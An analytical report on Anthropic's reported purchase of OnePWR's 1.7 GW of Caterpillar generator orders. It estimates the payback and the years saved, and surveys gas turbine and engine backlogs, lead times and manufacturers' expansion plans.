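
Someone who takes over an order usually pays more than the original buyer and gets the machines sooner than with a new order. It pays to do this if

**yearly margin per kilowatt × years saved > premium per kilowatt**

The margin is what the data center earns from each kilowatt of generators, after computing costs. The premium is how much more the order costs than the best alternative that would arrive later. The years saved are the extra time the data center runs. If the generators arrive two years early but the building is a year late, they save one year.

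The earlier estimate from Anthropic's second-quarter results was a margin of $6 billion to $7 billion a year per gigawatt of computing, or about $6,500 per kilowatt. Each kilowatt of computing needs about 1.5 kW of generators, so the margin is roughly $4,300 a year per kilowatt of generators.

Third-quarter figures give a similar result. Anthropic's revenue rose to $17.0 billion, and it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. If its computing costs rose by that whole amount, to $10.6 billion, the margin would be about $7 billion a year per gigawatt. (Both estimates spread the revenue over 3.5 GW, the capacity that Anthropic expected to have in 2026.)

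No public source gives any premium Anthropic paid for earlier delivery. If Anthropic could have bought generators for later delivery at the El Paso plant's price, the premium was $710 per kilowatt. At a margin of $4,300 per kilowatt a year, Anthropic would earn that back in two months, and the full $2,000 in less than six. But NextEra's estimate suggests that a new order might have cost more than $2,000, in which case Anthropic paid less than it would have for a later delivery.

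This calculation assumes that Anthropic would lose the sales without the generators. But it may be able to rent computers instead, in which case the generators save it only the extra cost of renting. The SpaceX deal, at $15 billion a year for a little over 300 MW (the capacity given in PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026)), implies a rent of almost $50,000 a year per kilowatt of computing. That is probably too high, because the 300 MW may be only some of the capacity Anthropic is renting. The part of SpaceX's filing that Willison (2026) quotes covers capacity at both of SpaceX's Memphis-area sites.

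If Anthropic instead gets a full gigawatt from SpaceX, the rent is $15,000 per kilowatt a year. Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that short-term computing costs "significantly more" than comparable computing under multi-year commitments, but it didn't give a percentage. If using its own power and leased chips saved it 20 percent, it would save $3,000 a year per kilowatt of computing, or $2,000 per kilowatt of generators. It would then earn back the $710 premium in a little over four months and the full price in a year. This is slower, but still quick for equipment that can run for decades.

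A late data center changes the answer much more than the choice of margin does. The table below uses the first margin, $4,300, and assumes that a new order would have supplied power two years after OnePWR's machines. It also includes $320 per kilowatt for paying two years early, at 8 percent interest a year on $2,000, which brings the total extra cost to $1,030 per kilowatt.

| Data center is late by | Time saved | Extra margin per kW | Gain or loss per kW | Gain or loss on 1.7 GW |
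|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 2 years | $8,600 | +$7,570 | +$12.9 billion |
| 12 months | 1 year | $4,300 | +$3,270 | +$5.6 billion |
| 18 months | 6 months | $2,150 | +$1,120 | +$1.9 billion |
| 24 months | None | $0 | –$1,030 | –$1.8 billion |

On these assumptions, the purchase was a better choice than ordering new generators and waiting, as long as the data center is no more than about 21 months late. With the lower margin from the rental comparison, the limit is about 18 months.

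The gains in the table are too precise to take literally, and the largest are probably too high. Anthropic will not receive all of the generators at once, so some will save less time than others. It also uses part of its computing to train models, which brings in no revenue right away, and additional capacity may earn less than the average. A delay would not necessarily cause the whole loss, because Anthropic could use the generators at another site or sell them. It should get a good price as long as other buyers are waiting for such machines. The loss would be worst if many data centers were late or demand for AI fell, because others would then be selling generators too.

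Anthropic has to make this bet well before it knows how much computing it will need. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts so that it can still meet its obligations if demand falls short (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). This leaves it short of computing when growth is faster, as happened in 2026. Extra generators are a fairly cheap way to prepare for faster growth, as are early data center leases under Anthropic Direct.

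### $3.4 billion next to $900 billion

Anthropic's S-1 amendment of 2 November put its total commitments at $895 billion, and its amendment of 10 November raised the figure to $900.9 billion. Reports on the deal differ because Stan's article came out between the two amendments and Hong wrote after the second.

EconoTimes gave no reason for the increase, but totals of this size can change quickly. Rijo noted that Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud service rose from $114.5 billion in the October filing to $121.3 billion a week later. That $6.8 billion rise was twice the price of the generators.

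The total covers purchases and leases that run until 2045, including data centers that have not opened, so it is not a debt that Anthropic owes today. About $213.8 billion of the earlier total came from agreements that someone could still terminate or that depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding the money to build, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The total also excludes $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expected to pay under agreements without a fixed price.

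The $3.4 billion generator price is small next to these amounts. Anthropic had $70.7 billion of commitments due in the 12 months after 30 September. If half of the generator price falls due in that period, that half is equal to 2.4 percent of those commitments. The whole price is about 18 days of revenue at the third-quarter rate, or less than three months of rent to SpaceX.

It is also less than the $5.0 billion that Anthropic spent on short-term computing in the third quarter. Some of that computing would have cost less under a long-term commitment, but Anthropic can't make full use of such commitments until it has data centers with power. If the generators run, they won't have to replace much rented computing to cover their cost.

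A long delay can therefore cost Anthropic more than the generators did. If the 1.7 GW supports 1.1 GW of computing, Anthropic would earn about $7 billion a year from it at the margin estimated above, or $600 million a month. Overpaying by $350 per kilowatt would cost Anthropic about as much as a one-month delay. This is probably why Anthropic was willing to take over orders from a company in financial difficulty, even though it couldn't choose the machines itself.

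### Was it the largest purchase of its kind?

According to the Financial Times, this was the largest known purchase of power equipment by an AI company. Stan relays this as the "biggest known single buy", Chang as the largest single purchase, and Hong as the largest direct investment. The differences in wording matter because some deals are larger by another measure.

SpaceX comes closest to Anthropic's $3.4 billion, with about $2.9 billion in turbine deals. On 30 April 2026, it agreed to buy about $2 billion of mobile gas turbines and related equipment from one company, according to Gizmodo's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Nearly $3 Billion Investment in Gas Turbines*. In the first three months of the year, it had also signed agreements to buy $925 million of turbines through 2029. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing reveals Musk’s clean energy contradiction* gives a slightly lower total of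 $2.8 billion.

However, Anthropic's price reportedly includes installation, and SpaceX's apparently does not. Installation would have to make up more than 41 percent of Anthropic's price for its equipment to have cost less than SpaceX's single $2 billion purchase, which is possible but seems high. It would have to make up only about 14 percent for the equipment to have cost less than SpaceX's combined $2.9 billion, which is quite plausible. So Anthropic probably made the largest single purchase, but SpaceX may have bought more equipment in total. Including the estimated $1 billion for APR Energy, Musk and his companies have spent about $3.9 billion on gas power, more than Anthropic paid OnePWR.

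The claim is weaker when measured by capacity. Gizmodo doesn't give the capacity of SpaceX's turbines. At the $2,000 per kilowatt that Anthropic paid, $2 billion would buy 1 GW, but at the price of the APR fleet it would buy at least 2 GW, more than Anthropic got. The engines at the OpenAI campus total at least 2.1 GW, and VoltaGrid agreed to supply 2.3 GW for Oracle. Those two projects don't contradict the Financial Times, because in both, the AI company gets its electricity through a supplier instead of buying the machines.

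Google is also an AI company, and its parent, Alphabet, paid more for Intersect ($4.75 billion) than Anthropic paid in the OnePWR deal. But Alphabet bought a business with staff and unfinished projects, not a set of generators. That difference justifies leaving Intersect out of the comparison only if Anthropic bought just equipment. Piper Sandler described the OnePWR deal as the sale of a platform, which would make Intersect the fairer comparison.

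Other AI companies may have bought generators without telling anyone, particularly private companies, which do not have to publish their large contracts. Musk did not announce the APR Energy purchase, and SpaceX disclosed its turbine agreements when it filed to sell shares. Anthropic's deal remained secret for more than a month after it signed.

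## How long buyers wait for gas engines and turbines

A new buyer ordering gas engines in late 2026 would probably have waited between a year and a half and three years. OnePWR more likely ordered these engines than turbines. The six-year waitlist that Anthropic skipped, according to the Tom's Hardware headline, matches an industry estimate for large gas turbines, which Caterpillar doesn't make.

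### Where the six-year figure comes from

The figure almost certainly comes from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Reuters published an analysis, *AI power rush sends data centres hunting for used turbines* (2026), on 9 November, the same day as the Tom's Hardware article. In it, Wood Mackenzie senior analyst Aurora Tenorio put the average wait for a new gas turbine in the United States at about six years, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Data Centers Are Buying Used Gas Turbines and Jet-Derived Units* (2026). Tom's Hardware relied on Reuters for its account of the OnePWR deal, so its reporter may well have seen the turbine story too.

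The estimate was already seven months old by November. Wood Mackenzie had published a study of the US turbine market in April, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026). In Wood Mackenzie's press release, *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*, Tenorio described "six-year lead times and order books sold through 2027". The April and November figures come from the same analyst, so they count as one source.

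Wood Mackenzie's release is mainly about turbines for power stations. It covers the production plans of GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, and gives a 9.2 GW plant that could need 24 to 30 heavy-duty turbines as an example of a big customer. It doesn't mention Caterpillar or piston engines.

Six years is at the high end even for large turbines. Tenorio told Reuters that buyers and manufacturers were mostly discussing deliveries in 2030 and 2031, three to five years after November 2026. If factories were sold out only through 2027, a customer could in principle have ordered a turbine in April 2026 for delivery in 2028. Wood Mackenzie may be including the time until the plant runs, or counting reserved slots as sold.

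Other estimates are mostly shorter. Bobby Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the US-based Electric Power Research Institute, told Manufacturing Dive in April that a large turbine would take about five years to deliver. He wrote in his own article that turbines ordered now would start operating in 2031 on average. Javier Cavada, who runs Mitsubishi Power's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, also put delivery times at five years, in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026).

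The wait reported in the trade magazine POWER comes closest to six years. In *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power*, Robb (2026) reported in September that new turbine orders would not be delivered until 2032, between five and a little over six years later. Because of the wait, some data centers have turned to boilers and steam turbines instead.

### The queues at the large turbine makers

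Siemens Energy's gas turbine backlog, the orders it has accepted but not yet delivered, was about 60 GW at the end of March 2026, S&P Global reported. By August it was close to 70 GW, after the company booked 15 GW of new orders in one quarter (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

The company's managers have described the wait in several ways:

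- In April, Jessica Jensen, a regional sales executive, said that production was sold out and that the company was filling orders for 2030 and 2031, according to Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026). She also said that Siemens had received more orders in 18 months than in the previous two decades.
- In June, another executive told S&P Global that the company was booked out until its 2028 fiscal year, which starts in October 2027, and that slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly.
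- In August, executives gave lead times of three years or more.

Reservations probably explain part of the differences. A customer can usually pay a fee to hold a production slot before committing to buy a turbine. A firm order obliges the customer to pay for the turbine and the manufacturer to deliver it, while a reservation can lapse and free the slot for someone else. Siemens Energy expected orders and reservations together to reach 90 to 100 GW by the end of September. It aims to turn reservations into firm orders within 6 to 12 months on average.

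The company's own numbers show how much this matters. Its backlog grew by about 10 GW in a quarter in which it booked 15 GW, so it must have delivered about 5 GW, or 20 GW a year. At that rate:

**70 GW of orders ÷ 20 GW a year = 3.5 years**

**95 GW of orders and reservations ÷ 20 GW a year = 4.75 years**

Counting only firm orders gives a wait of 3.5 years, which fits the August statement of three years or more. Including reserved slots raises it to 4.75 years, which fits Jensen's dates of 2030 and 2031. Two salespeople can therefore both be right while quoting waits more than a year apart, if only one of them treats reserved slots as taken.

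This division gives only a rough answer, though. The 5 GW is the difference between rounded figures. If Siemens Energy actually delivered 4 GW that quarter, the wait for the firm orders alone is 4.4 years, and if it delivered 7 GW, the wait is 2.5 years. The method also assumes that output stays the same, although the company is expanding its factories. It assumes that customers want their turbines as soon as possible, but many don't because their sites won't be ready. A factory may also have a free slot for one model while another has sold out for years.

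According to every report of the deal, OnePWR had orders. If it had held only reservations, Anthropic would have got a place in the queue but might still have had to negotiate a price with Caterpillar.

Mitsubishi's turbine backlog is smaller but also growing. It rose to 32 GW from 23 GW in 2025, according to the energy training company EUCI. In the quarter it reported on in August, Mitsubishi booked ten large turbines, six for Japan and four for the United States.

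GE Vernova's backlog in dollars gives little idea of how long a customer waits for a gas turbine, because the company also sells wind turbines, grid equipment and years of maintenance. In the third quarter of 2026 it took orders worth $29.3 billion, almost double the year before, and its backlog grew by $20 billion, according to a German stock market report, *GE Vernova* (2026). ServerNews put the backlog at $197 billion.

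Wood Mackenzie's worldwide figure of 110 GW of orders at the end of 2025 is probably the amount ordered in one year, which would match Cavada's estimate that annual demand has passed 100 GW. It can hardly be the total backlog, because Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi alone had about 100 GW by August. Factories can make 60 to 70 GW a year, so they could also clear a 110 GW backlog in under two years, yet the waits being quoted are five or six years. If 110 GW is one year's orders, each such year adds 40 to 50 GW to the queue, or seven to ten months of production.

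### Caterpillar's $78 billion backlog

Caterpillar's backlog reached $72.1 billion at the end of June 2026, up 92 percent in a year, according to Jessen (2026), in *Critical Minerals*. Three months later it was $78 billion, almost double the figure of a year earlier, according to Owens (2026), in *Caterpillar expands production of engines and turbines to meet data center demand*. Caterpillar's sales and revenues in that quarter were a record $20.7 billion. Because the backlog still grew by about $6 billion, the company must have taken roughly $1.30 in new orders for every dollar of sales.

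These totals cover the whole company, including excavators and mining trucks. The Power and Energy division, which makes the engines and turbines, had sales of $8.8 billion in the third quarter, or 43 percent of the total. The same share of the backlog would be about $33 billion. The division's actual backlog is probably larger, since customers order generators further ahead than bulldozers, but some of it is for engines with other uses, such as pumping gas.

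Kyle Epley, Caterpillar's chief financial officer, said in August that only 59 percent of the company's $72.1 billion backlog was due to ship within 12 months. That left about $30 billion for later, and some of the contracts ran to 2030. At sales of $20.7 billion a quarter, Caterpillar could in theory work through a backlog of $78 billion in about 11 months. That estimate is misleading because a large part of its sales comes from machines that customers order and receive within the year, which hardly appear in the backlog.

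On the 29 October earnings call, Caterpillar managers said some large turbine orders were for delivery as late as 2030 and engine orders extended into 2029, according to Prior (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Boom Pushes Caterpillar (NYSE: CAT) Order Book To Record Levels*. They named manufacturing capacity as the main limit on the division's growth.

These are the latest dates in the order book, so they are better read as a rough upper limit than as the typical wait. A company building a campus in stages might order engines in 2026 and ask for the last of them in 2029, even if Caterpillar could deliver sooner. If no engine order runs beyond 2029, a new customer should be able to get engines by then, about three years after the call. The same reasoning gives 2030 for turbines, or about four years.

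The queue may not have lengthened as fast as the backlog grew. Epley said the share of the backlog due within 12 months had been stable for three quarters. That share should have fallen if deliveries had failed to keep up with orders. But the figure covers the whole company, so a rise in orders for construction machines could hide a longer wait for generators.

Caterpillar's sales to power producers are growing. Jessen reported that sales of large generator sets and turbines for data centers rose 72 percent in the second quarter. The power generation business grew 30 percent in the third quarter, according to ServerNews' *Caterpillar нарастит производство поршневых двигателей и турбин в ответ на спрос* (2026). The two figures may not cover exactly the same products, so the lower third-quarter figure is not good evidence of a slowdown.

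### Other engine suppliers

Caterpillar's competitors in large gas engines include Cummins, INNIO, which makes the Jenbacher range, and the Finnish company Wärtsilä. According to Bot Mutiny, Anders Lindberg, the president of Wärtsilä's energy business, told Reuters that it had booked about 3 GW of engine orders for US data centers, less than twice the 1.7 GW that Anthropic took over in one deal. Another 1.7 GW order would be a very large addition for any of these manufacturers, and the buyer would probably have to wait longer than for a 50 MW order.

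Companies that assemble engines into complete power systems can also have long queues. VoltaGrid, for example, combines other manufacturers' engines with its own controls. In 2026 it had an order book of about 7.5 GW that extended through 2030, according to Converge Digest's *VoltaGrid Lands $1B From Blackstone and Halliburton*. It was also buying Propell, a longtime supplier that builds engine and turbine systems, and planned two new plants in Texas able to produce about 300 MW a month.

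At 300 MW a month, VoltaGrid could supply 7.5 GW in 25 months. But it hasn't built the plants yet, it needs engines for the systems, and some customers won't want their power until 2029 or 2030. A new customer could wait much more or much less than 25 months, depending on whether VoltaGrid already has unclaimed engines on order.

The same engine can also appear in both the manufacturer's backlog and that of the company that packages it, so adding VoltaGrid's 7.5 GW to the manufacturers' totals would overstate how many machines customers are waiting for.

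Smaller suppliers can sometimes deliver faster. In August, ERock forecast that it would work through most of its backlog by the end of 2027, which implies a wait of up to about a year and a half for many of its customers. This is the best available indication of the shorter waits for engines, although ERock's machines are smaller than those Caterpillar usually sells to data centers.

### Small turbines and converted jet engines

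OnePWR's machines could also be turbines from Caterpillar's subsidiary Solar Turbines. Estimated wait times vary more for small turbines than for any other machine. Noble put the wait at 18 to 36 months in April, but in November Dan Poole of ReflowX, a marketplace for used equipment, told Reuters that new 14.5 MW units from Solar Turbines would take five years.

Poole's figure is newer and is specific to the brand that Caterpillar owns, but he sells used turbines, and a long wait for new ones is good for his business. Five years from November 2026 is late 2031, at least ten months after the latest turbine deliveries that Caterpillar's managers mentioned. He may have been describing one popular model or including installation time. Noble's estimate may have become too low, since it was seven months older and covered small turbines in general. A wait of two to four years seems more likely than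 either extreme.

Developers who can't wait that long have been buying used machines. ReflowX recently sold a pair of the 14.5 MW units for $12.5 million, while a new pair would cost about $35 million. The discount is usually smaller. Used turbines in good condition sell for $1.5 million to $1.7 million per megawatt, according to Zach Machuca of Origin Partners, and the research firm Aurora Energy Research puts new ones at $2 million to $2.5 million. 凤凰网 noted in its summary of the Reuters analysis that the supply of used turbines is limited and that buyers have to check the maintenance history and remaining life. It also reported that one project was combining more than 100 small turbines of different makes and models at a single site.

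Buyers can also shorten the wait by ordering turbines based on jet engines. In April 2026 the manufacturer ProEnergy announced that it would supply 13 of them, totaling 650 MW, to the AI infrastructure company Crusoe by summer 2027. ProEnergy builds these 50 MW units around overhauled aircraft engine cores, EconoTimes reported, so it doesn't depend on a factory for all of the hardest parts. The wait of 14 to 17 months is the shortest for any turbine order in this section, even though the order is fairly large. But 650 MW is well under half of the 1.7 GW that Anthropic took over, and the next customer may have to wait longer.

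### Quoted waits by machine type

The table mixes averages, delivery dates for particular orders, and the latest dates in a manufacturer's order book. Sizes are for one unit.

| Machine | Typical size | Quoted wait or delivery date | Source | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large turbine | Several hundred MW | About 6 years on average in the US | Wood Mackenzie | April 2026, repeated in November |
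| Large turbine | Several hundred MW | About 5 years | Noble, in Manufacturing Dive | April 2026 |
| Large turbine, Siemens Energy | Several hundred MW | 2030 to 2031 | Argus | April 2026 |
| Large turbine, Siemens Energy | Several hundred MW | 3 years or more | Penrod | August 2026 |
| Gas turbine, size not given | – | 5 years | Cavada, in S&P Global | July 2026 |
| Gas turbine, size not given | – | 2032 | Robb | September 2026 |
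| Converted jet engine, ProEnergy | 50 MW | 14 to 17 months | EconoTimes | April 2026 |
| Small turbine | A few MW to tens of MW | 18 to 36 months | Noble, in Manufacturing Dive | April 2026 |
| Small turbine, Solar Turbines | 14.5 MW | 5 years | Poole, in Bot Mutiny | November 2026 |
| Large turbine orders, Caterpillar | Up to about 38 MW | Latest orders for 2030 | Prior | October 2026 |
| Gas engine, Caterpillar | About 2.5 MW | Latest orders for 2029 | Prior | October 2026 |

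Caterpillar's "large" turbines are small by the power industry's standards, so its 2030 date is not for the machines with the six-year wait.

### How many years did Anthropic save?

The simplest estimate of the wait comes from OnePWR's order. OnePWR placed it around the autumn of 2024, and the last generators should arrive around the autumn of 2028, about four years later. Anthropic took over the order halfway through that period. If Anthropic had placed a new order instead, and Caterpillar had delivered it on the same schedule, every machine would have arrived two years later.

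This estimate could be too short or too long. Caterpillar's backlog has roughly doubled since the autumn of 2025, so a new order might take longer than OnePWR's did. But OnePWR may have asked for deliveries over several years because it could not pay for everything at once or had nowhere to put the machines, in which case a customer without those limits might have received them faster.

The quoted waits give another estimate of how much time Anthropic saved. Anthropic's machines should arrive in stages over two years, so the average wait is about one year. Anthropic saved the whole quoted wait if a new order would also have arrived over two years, starting at the end of that wait, and one year less if the new order would have arrived all at once at that point.

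| Machine | Wait for a new order | Saved if the new order arrives all at once | Saved if it arrives over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas engine | 1.5 to 3 years | 0.5 to 2 years | 1.5 to 3 years |
| Small turbine | 1.5 to 5 years | 0.5 to 4 years | 1.5 to 5 years |
| Large turbine | 3 to 6 years | 2 to 5 years | 3 to 6 years |

The lower end of the wait for engines is based on ERock, and the upper end on Caterpillar's latest delivery dates. An order for 1.7 GW could mean 680 engines, which a manufacturer is unlikely to deliver all at once, so the last column is probably more accurate. It also agrees with the two years from OnePWR's schedule. If the machines are engines, Anthropic most likely saved about two years, and more than three would be surprising.

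If the generators are small turbines, taking over the orders probably saved two to four years. The five-year figure depends on Poole's estimate alone. For an order that includes both engines and turbines, the time saved would fall in between.

Anthropic saved six years only if the alternative was a large turbine with the longest quoted wait. That comparison is somewhat reasonable, because a power station with large turbines is one way to supply 1.7 GW. But a company that wanted power quickly would have combined smaller orders from several suppliers, as Anthropic had already started to do with ERock, and some of that equipment would have arrived in 2027. Compared with that approach, Anthropic saved perhaps a year on average and didn't have to find enough suppliers to reach 1.7 GW.

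## Why the queues formed and how manufacturers are responding

Orders for gas turbines and engines grew much faster than factories could expand. In March, GE Vernova (2026), one of the three dominant makers of large turbines, told investors that it had signed contracts for 8 GW in the first quarter of 2025 and 24 GW in the fourth. It was shipping only about 4 GW a quarter.

Utilities and other traditional customers placed most of these orders. GE Vernova (2026) said in April that 20 percent were explicitly for data centers, although some utilities are also buying turbines to serve data centers. Data center developers who found the turbine slots taken turned to engines, which utilities rarely buy. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier.

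### Why factories could not keep up

The hottest blades in a large turbine work in gas above the melting point of their metal. They survive because of internal cooling channels and a carefully controlled crystal structure, and only a few foundries can cast them. The same foundries supply jet engine makers and replacement blades for turbines already in service. Servicing is about two thirds of GE Vernova's power business, so new turbines compete for parts with a very large existing fleet.

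Engines are easier to make. Buyers can choose from more manufacturers, and the parts are less specialized, according to Electrical Contractor. But a big engine needs a heavy cast block and a crankshaft forged from a single piece of steel, and few forges can make the largest ones. Caterpillar also uses its large engines in mining trucks, ships and gas compressors, so customers in those industries are waiting for them along with data centers.

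Skilled machinists take years to train. GE Vernova is automating some of their work. It installed more than 200 new machines in its gas turbine factories in 2025, mostly in Greenville, South Carolina, and planned to add another 200 in 2026.

How long it takes to add a production line depends on what the company already has. Caterpillar (2026) told investors in August that it had converted a Kansas plant from making construction machine attachments to packaging turbines in less than 12 months. Its main engine expansion is much slower. Caterpillar announced the first stage in January 2024, and by April 2026 its backlog of large engines had grown more than 3.5 times, according to its *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). It then announced a second stage, with most of the spending between 2027 and 2029.

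Manufacturers also remember how earlier booms ended. US developers built roughly 200 GW of gas plants in the first half of the 2000s, many of them without long-term customers. When electricity prices fell and the energy trader Enron collapsed, developers canceled turbine orders and gave up their deposits, leaving factories with far too much capacity. Demand for large turbines fell again in the 2010s. In late 2017, GE announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business, and Siemens announced about 6,900, most of them in power generation.

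Caterpillar has been cautious too. It stopped making a 10 MW gas engine in 2022 because too few customers wanted it, and decided to restart production only after it had orders. For seven or eight years, the company had needed little new capital to increase sales because its factories had spare capacity, chief executive Joe Creed said in April, but the jump in orders used up that capacity.

### How manufacturers sell production slots

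Customers can reserve a GE Vernova turbine before they have a builder or a fuel supply, and many data center customers do so before choosing a site. They often pay a deposit of 20 to 25 percent of the price. Turning the reservation into a firm order usually takes 6 to 18 months. The turbines reserved at the end of 2025 were 10 to 20 percent more expensive, on average, than those already on firm order.

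Some customers pay before they know the full price. Maxim Power, a Canadian electricity producer, agreed to pay a nonrefundable deposit for one large turbine and negotiate the price later (Root, *GE Vernova Is Getting Cash Today for Deliveries in 2030*). Reservation fees seem to be newer in Europe. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said in June that customers there were now willing to pay them (Martin, 2026, *AI Boom Has European Buyers Paying Extra to Secure Gas Turbines*).

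Caterpillar's deposit and cancellation terms are not public. In contracts for large machines, the charge for canceling usually rises as the manufacturer buys parts and starts work. A buyer who cancels early may lose only the deposit, but canceling just before delivery can cost most of the price.

Caterpillar discloses that its orders for delivery several years ahead typically have price escalators, which can follow economic indicators. If OnePWR's orders had them, the later machines will cost more than the 2024 price, and some of the gain from rising prices would go to Caterpillar instead of OnePWR.

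A deposit lets a developer control far more equipment than it can afford. Suppose it orders $100 million of generators, pays $20 million, and sells the order after the market price has risen 16 percent. It gets back its $20 million and makes a $16 million profit, an 80 percent return. If the price falls 16 percent instead, it loses 80 percent of its deposit. It also has to find a customer or a buyer before the next installments are due.

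Holbrook and colleagues explain that such developers face a circular problem. Lenders insist on a signed customer, customers want a credible delivery date, and the developer can't offer a date until it has money for deposits. An early order gives the developer a date to show customers, but it still has to pay for the machines. The order is therefore worth more to a company that can easily pay for them, and a developer like OnePWR may do better by selling the order than by struggling to keep it.

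Joulent made a similar bet but kept its machines. It secured turbines and high-voltage equipment years before it had customers, which helped it win its deal with Chevron and Microsoft, according to Argus' *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026). But Joulent is the power development arm of an investment firm, Engine No. 1, which probably made it easier to hold the equipment until customers signed.

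### Resold slots and speculative orders

Holbrook and colleagues give one public price for a resold turbine slot. The buyer paid 16 percent more than the price fixed with the manufacturer, or 46 percent more once all costs were included. Buyers of resold slots can get a turbine within about two years instead of five.

Similar premiums on OnePWR's orders would be large for a small developer but not for Anthropic. If the machines alone had cost OnePWR $1,000 per kilowatt, a 16 percent premium on 1.7 GW would come to $272 million, and a 46 percent premium to $782 million. If each kilowatt of generators brings in $4,300 a year in margin, as estimated earlier, Anthropic would earn back even the larger premium in about six weeks. The premium may well have been smaller, because engines are easier to get than large turbines.

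Many of the resold slots come from failed projects, and others may come from projects that changed their design. In April 2026, the developer of Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico dropped plans for two gas plants, one of them with 54 turbines, and switched to fuel cells. If the developer had already ordered the turbines, other buyers could now get them. By June, the number of turbines for resale was rising sharply, according to *US Grid Constraints*, another SemiAnalysis report (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026).

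Some buyers order turbines without having a site for them. Holbrook and colleagues see this mainly with GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, and some of these speculators have made good money. OnePWR also ordered early, but it was probably not just speculating, since it would not have needed its transformers and switchgear only to resell its place in the queue.

Duplicate orders, in which a buyer holds slots with two manufacturers but plans to use only one, are harder to detect. Large deposits discourage them, but less so when the buyer can resell the spare slot at a profit. If prices fell, many buyers might try to get out of their orders at once, and the backlogs would shrink quickly.

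The same data center can also appear in two backlogs even when neither order is speculative. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said some customers install engines or other small machines first and plan to keep them as backup when their large turbines start running about five years later. Adding the two orders together overstates how much electricity the data center needs.

Speculation by data center developers probably explains only a small part of the queue for large turbines. In April, GE Vernova had 44 GW of firm orders and 56 GW of reservations. About a third of its reservations in March were for data centers, and the same share of April's reservations would be roughly 19 GW. If all of those lapsed, the company would still have 81 GW under contract, or about four years of production at the 20 GW a year it was aiming for by mid-2026, according to MarketBeat (2026). This estimate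 doesn't count any speculative orders for ordinary power plants.

Caterpillar's backlog may understate demand. In April the company agreed to supply up to 2.1 GW of gas generators over five years to PROPWR, the power business of an oilfield service company, but the orders will enter the backlog only gradually. The agreement was Caterpillar's sixth for at least 1 GW of generators to be used as a main power supply.

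Permits are a much worse guide to demand than orders. Holbrook and colleagues found that the Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas has applied for an air permit for 5,230 MW of generators but has contracted enough gas for only about 750 MW of the engines it has ordered.

### What the manufacturers are building

| Company | Machines | Planned output | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar | Large engines | Nearly 3 times the 2024 level | Most spending in 2027–2029 |
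| Caterpillar | 10 MW gas engine | About 1.5 GW a year | First deliveries in late 2026, full output around early 2028 |
| Caterpillar | Turbines | 2.5 times the 2024 level | Announced in November 2025 |
| INNIO | Gas engines | About 10 GW a year, up from 3.5 GW | 2025 to 2030 |
| Mesa Power Solutions | Gas generators | 2 GW a year | Campus opened in August 2026 |
| ERock | Systems with small gas engines | 1.2 GW, presumably per year | End of 2026 |
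| GE Vernova | Gas turbines | About 20 GW a year | Mid-2026 |
| GE Vernova | Turbines of 60 to 100 MW | 2 GW more, from a factory in France | Announced in December 2025 |

Caterpillar had originally planned to double its output of large engines. The increase it announced in April adds about 15 GW a year, and the company hopes to produce the first of these extra engines in 2027. Together with earlier plans for 50 GW, this brings its target to 65 GW a year by 2030. That is 38 times Anthropic's purchase, but much of it will be backup generators and engines for other industries.

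The 65 GW does not include the 10 MW engine, which Caterpillar used to sell mainly for ships under the MaK brand. Caterpillar had also developed a gas version for power plants. It could restart production with little investment because it still had suppliers and supported existing customers. At full output, the line could make about 150 engines a year, almost enough for Anthropic's 1.7 GW. OnePWR's orders probably don't include this model, since Caterpillar wasn't making it in 2024.

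These plans are not a huge risk for Caterpillar. It expected to invest about $3.5 billion in 2026, less than 5 percent of its revenue, and to spend twice as much over the next five years as in the previous five. Caterpillar (2026) told investors in February that the investment was not significant for the company as a whole. Not all of it is for generators. Industrial Info Resources counts nearly $2 billion of active and proposed projects in *Caterpillar Rides U.S. Demand for Data Centers, Mines*.

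Mesa is spending far less, with its new Wyoming campus costing $70 million, according to POWER Magazine's *Mesa Power Solutions Expands With $70 Million Wyoming Manufacturing Campus* (2026). This is so little for 2 GW a year that Mesa presumably assembles generators around other companies' engines. More assembly plants speed up deliveries only if the delays come from assembly rather than a shortage of engines.

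Some companies are new to the business. Boom Supersonic, a startup that set out to build supersonic airliners, now offers its jet engine as a 42 MW generator. Crusoe has ordered 29 of them, or about 1.2 GW. In large turbines, South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of US orders, ServerNews reported.

The established turbine makers are also expanding production, but their orders are still growing faster. According to Bloomberg Government's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026), GE Vernova had raised production several times in 16 months by January and was still sold out through 2028. By the end of September, the company had 122 GW of orders and reservations, about six years of production at 20 GW a year, and it expected to have at least 130 GW by the end of 2026 (GE Vernova, 2026).

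### Shortage or overcapacity?

SemiAnalysis expects the shortage to last because data centers are growing faster than the grid. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that the US will add 84 GW of data centers in 2030, up from 21 GW in 2026. They expect the grid to gain only about 15 GW of dependable capacity a year, rising to a little over 20 GW by the end of the decade, and other customers need some of that. They think the grid as a whole will have no spare capacity by 2027, and that data centers will need more than 50 GW of on-site power equipment a year by 2029.

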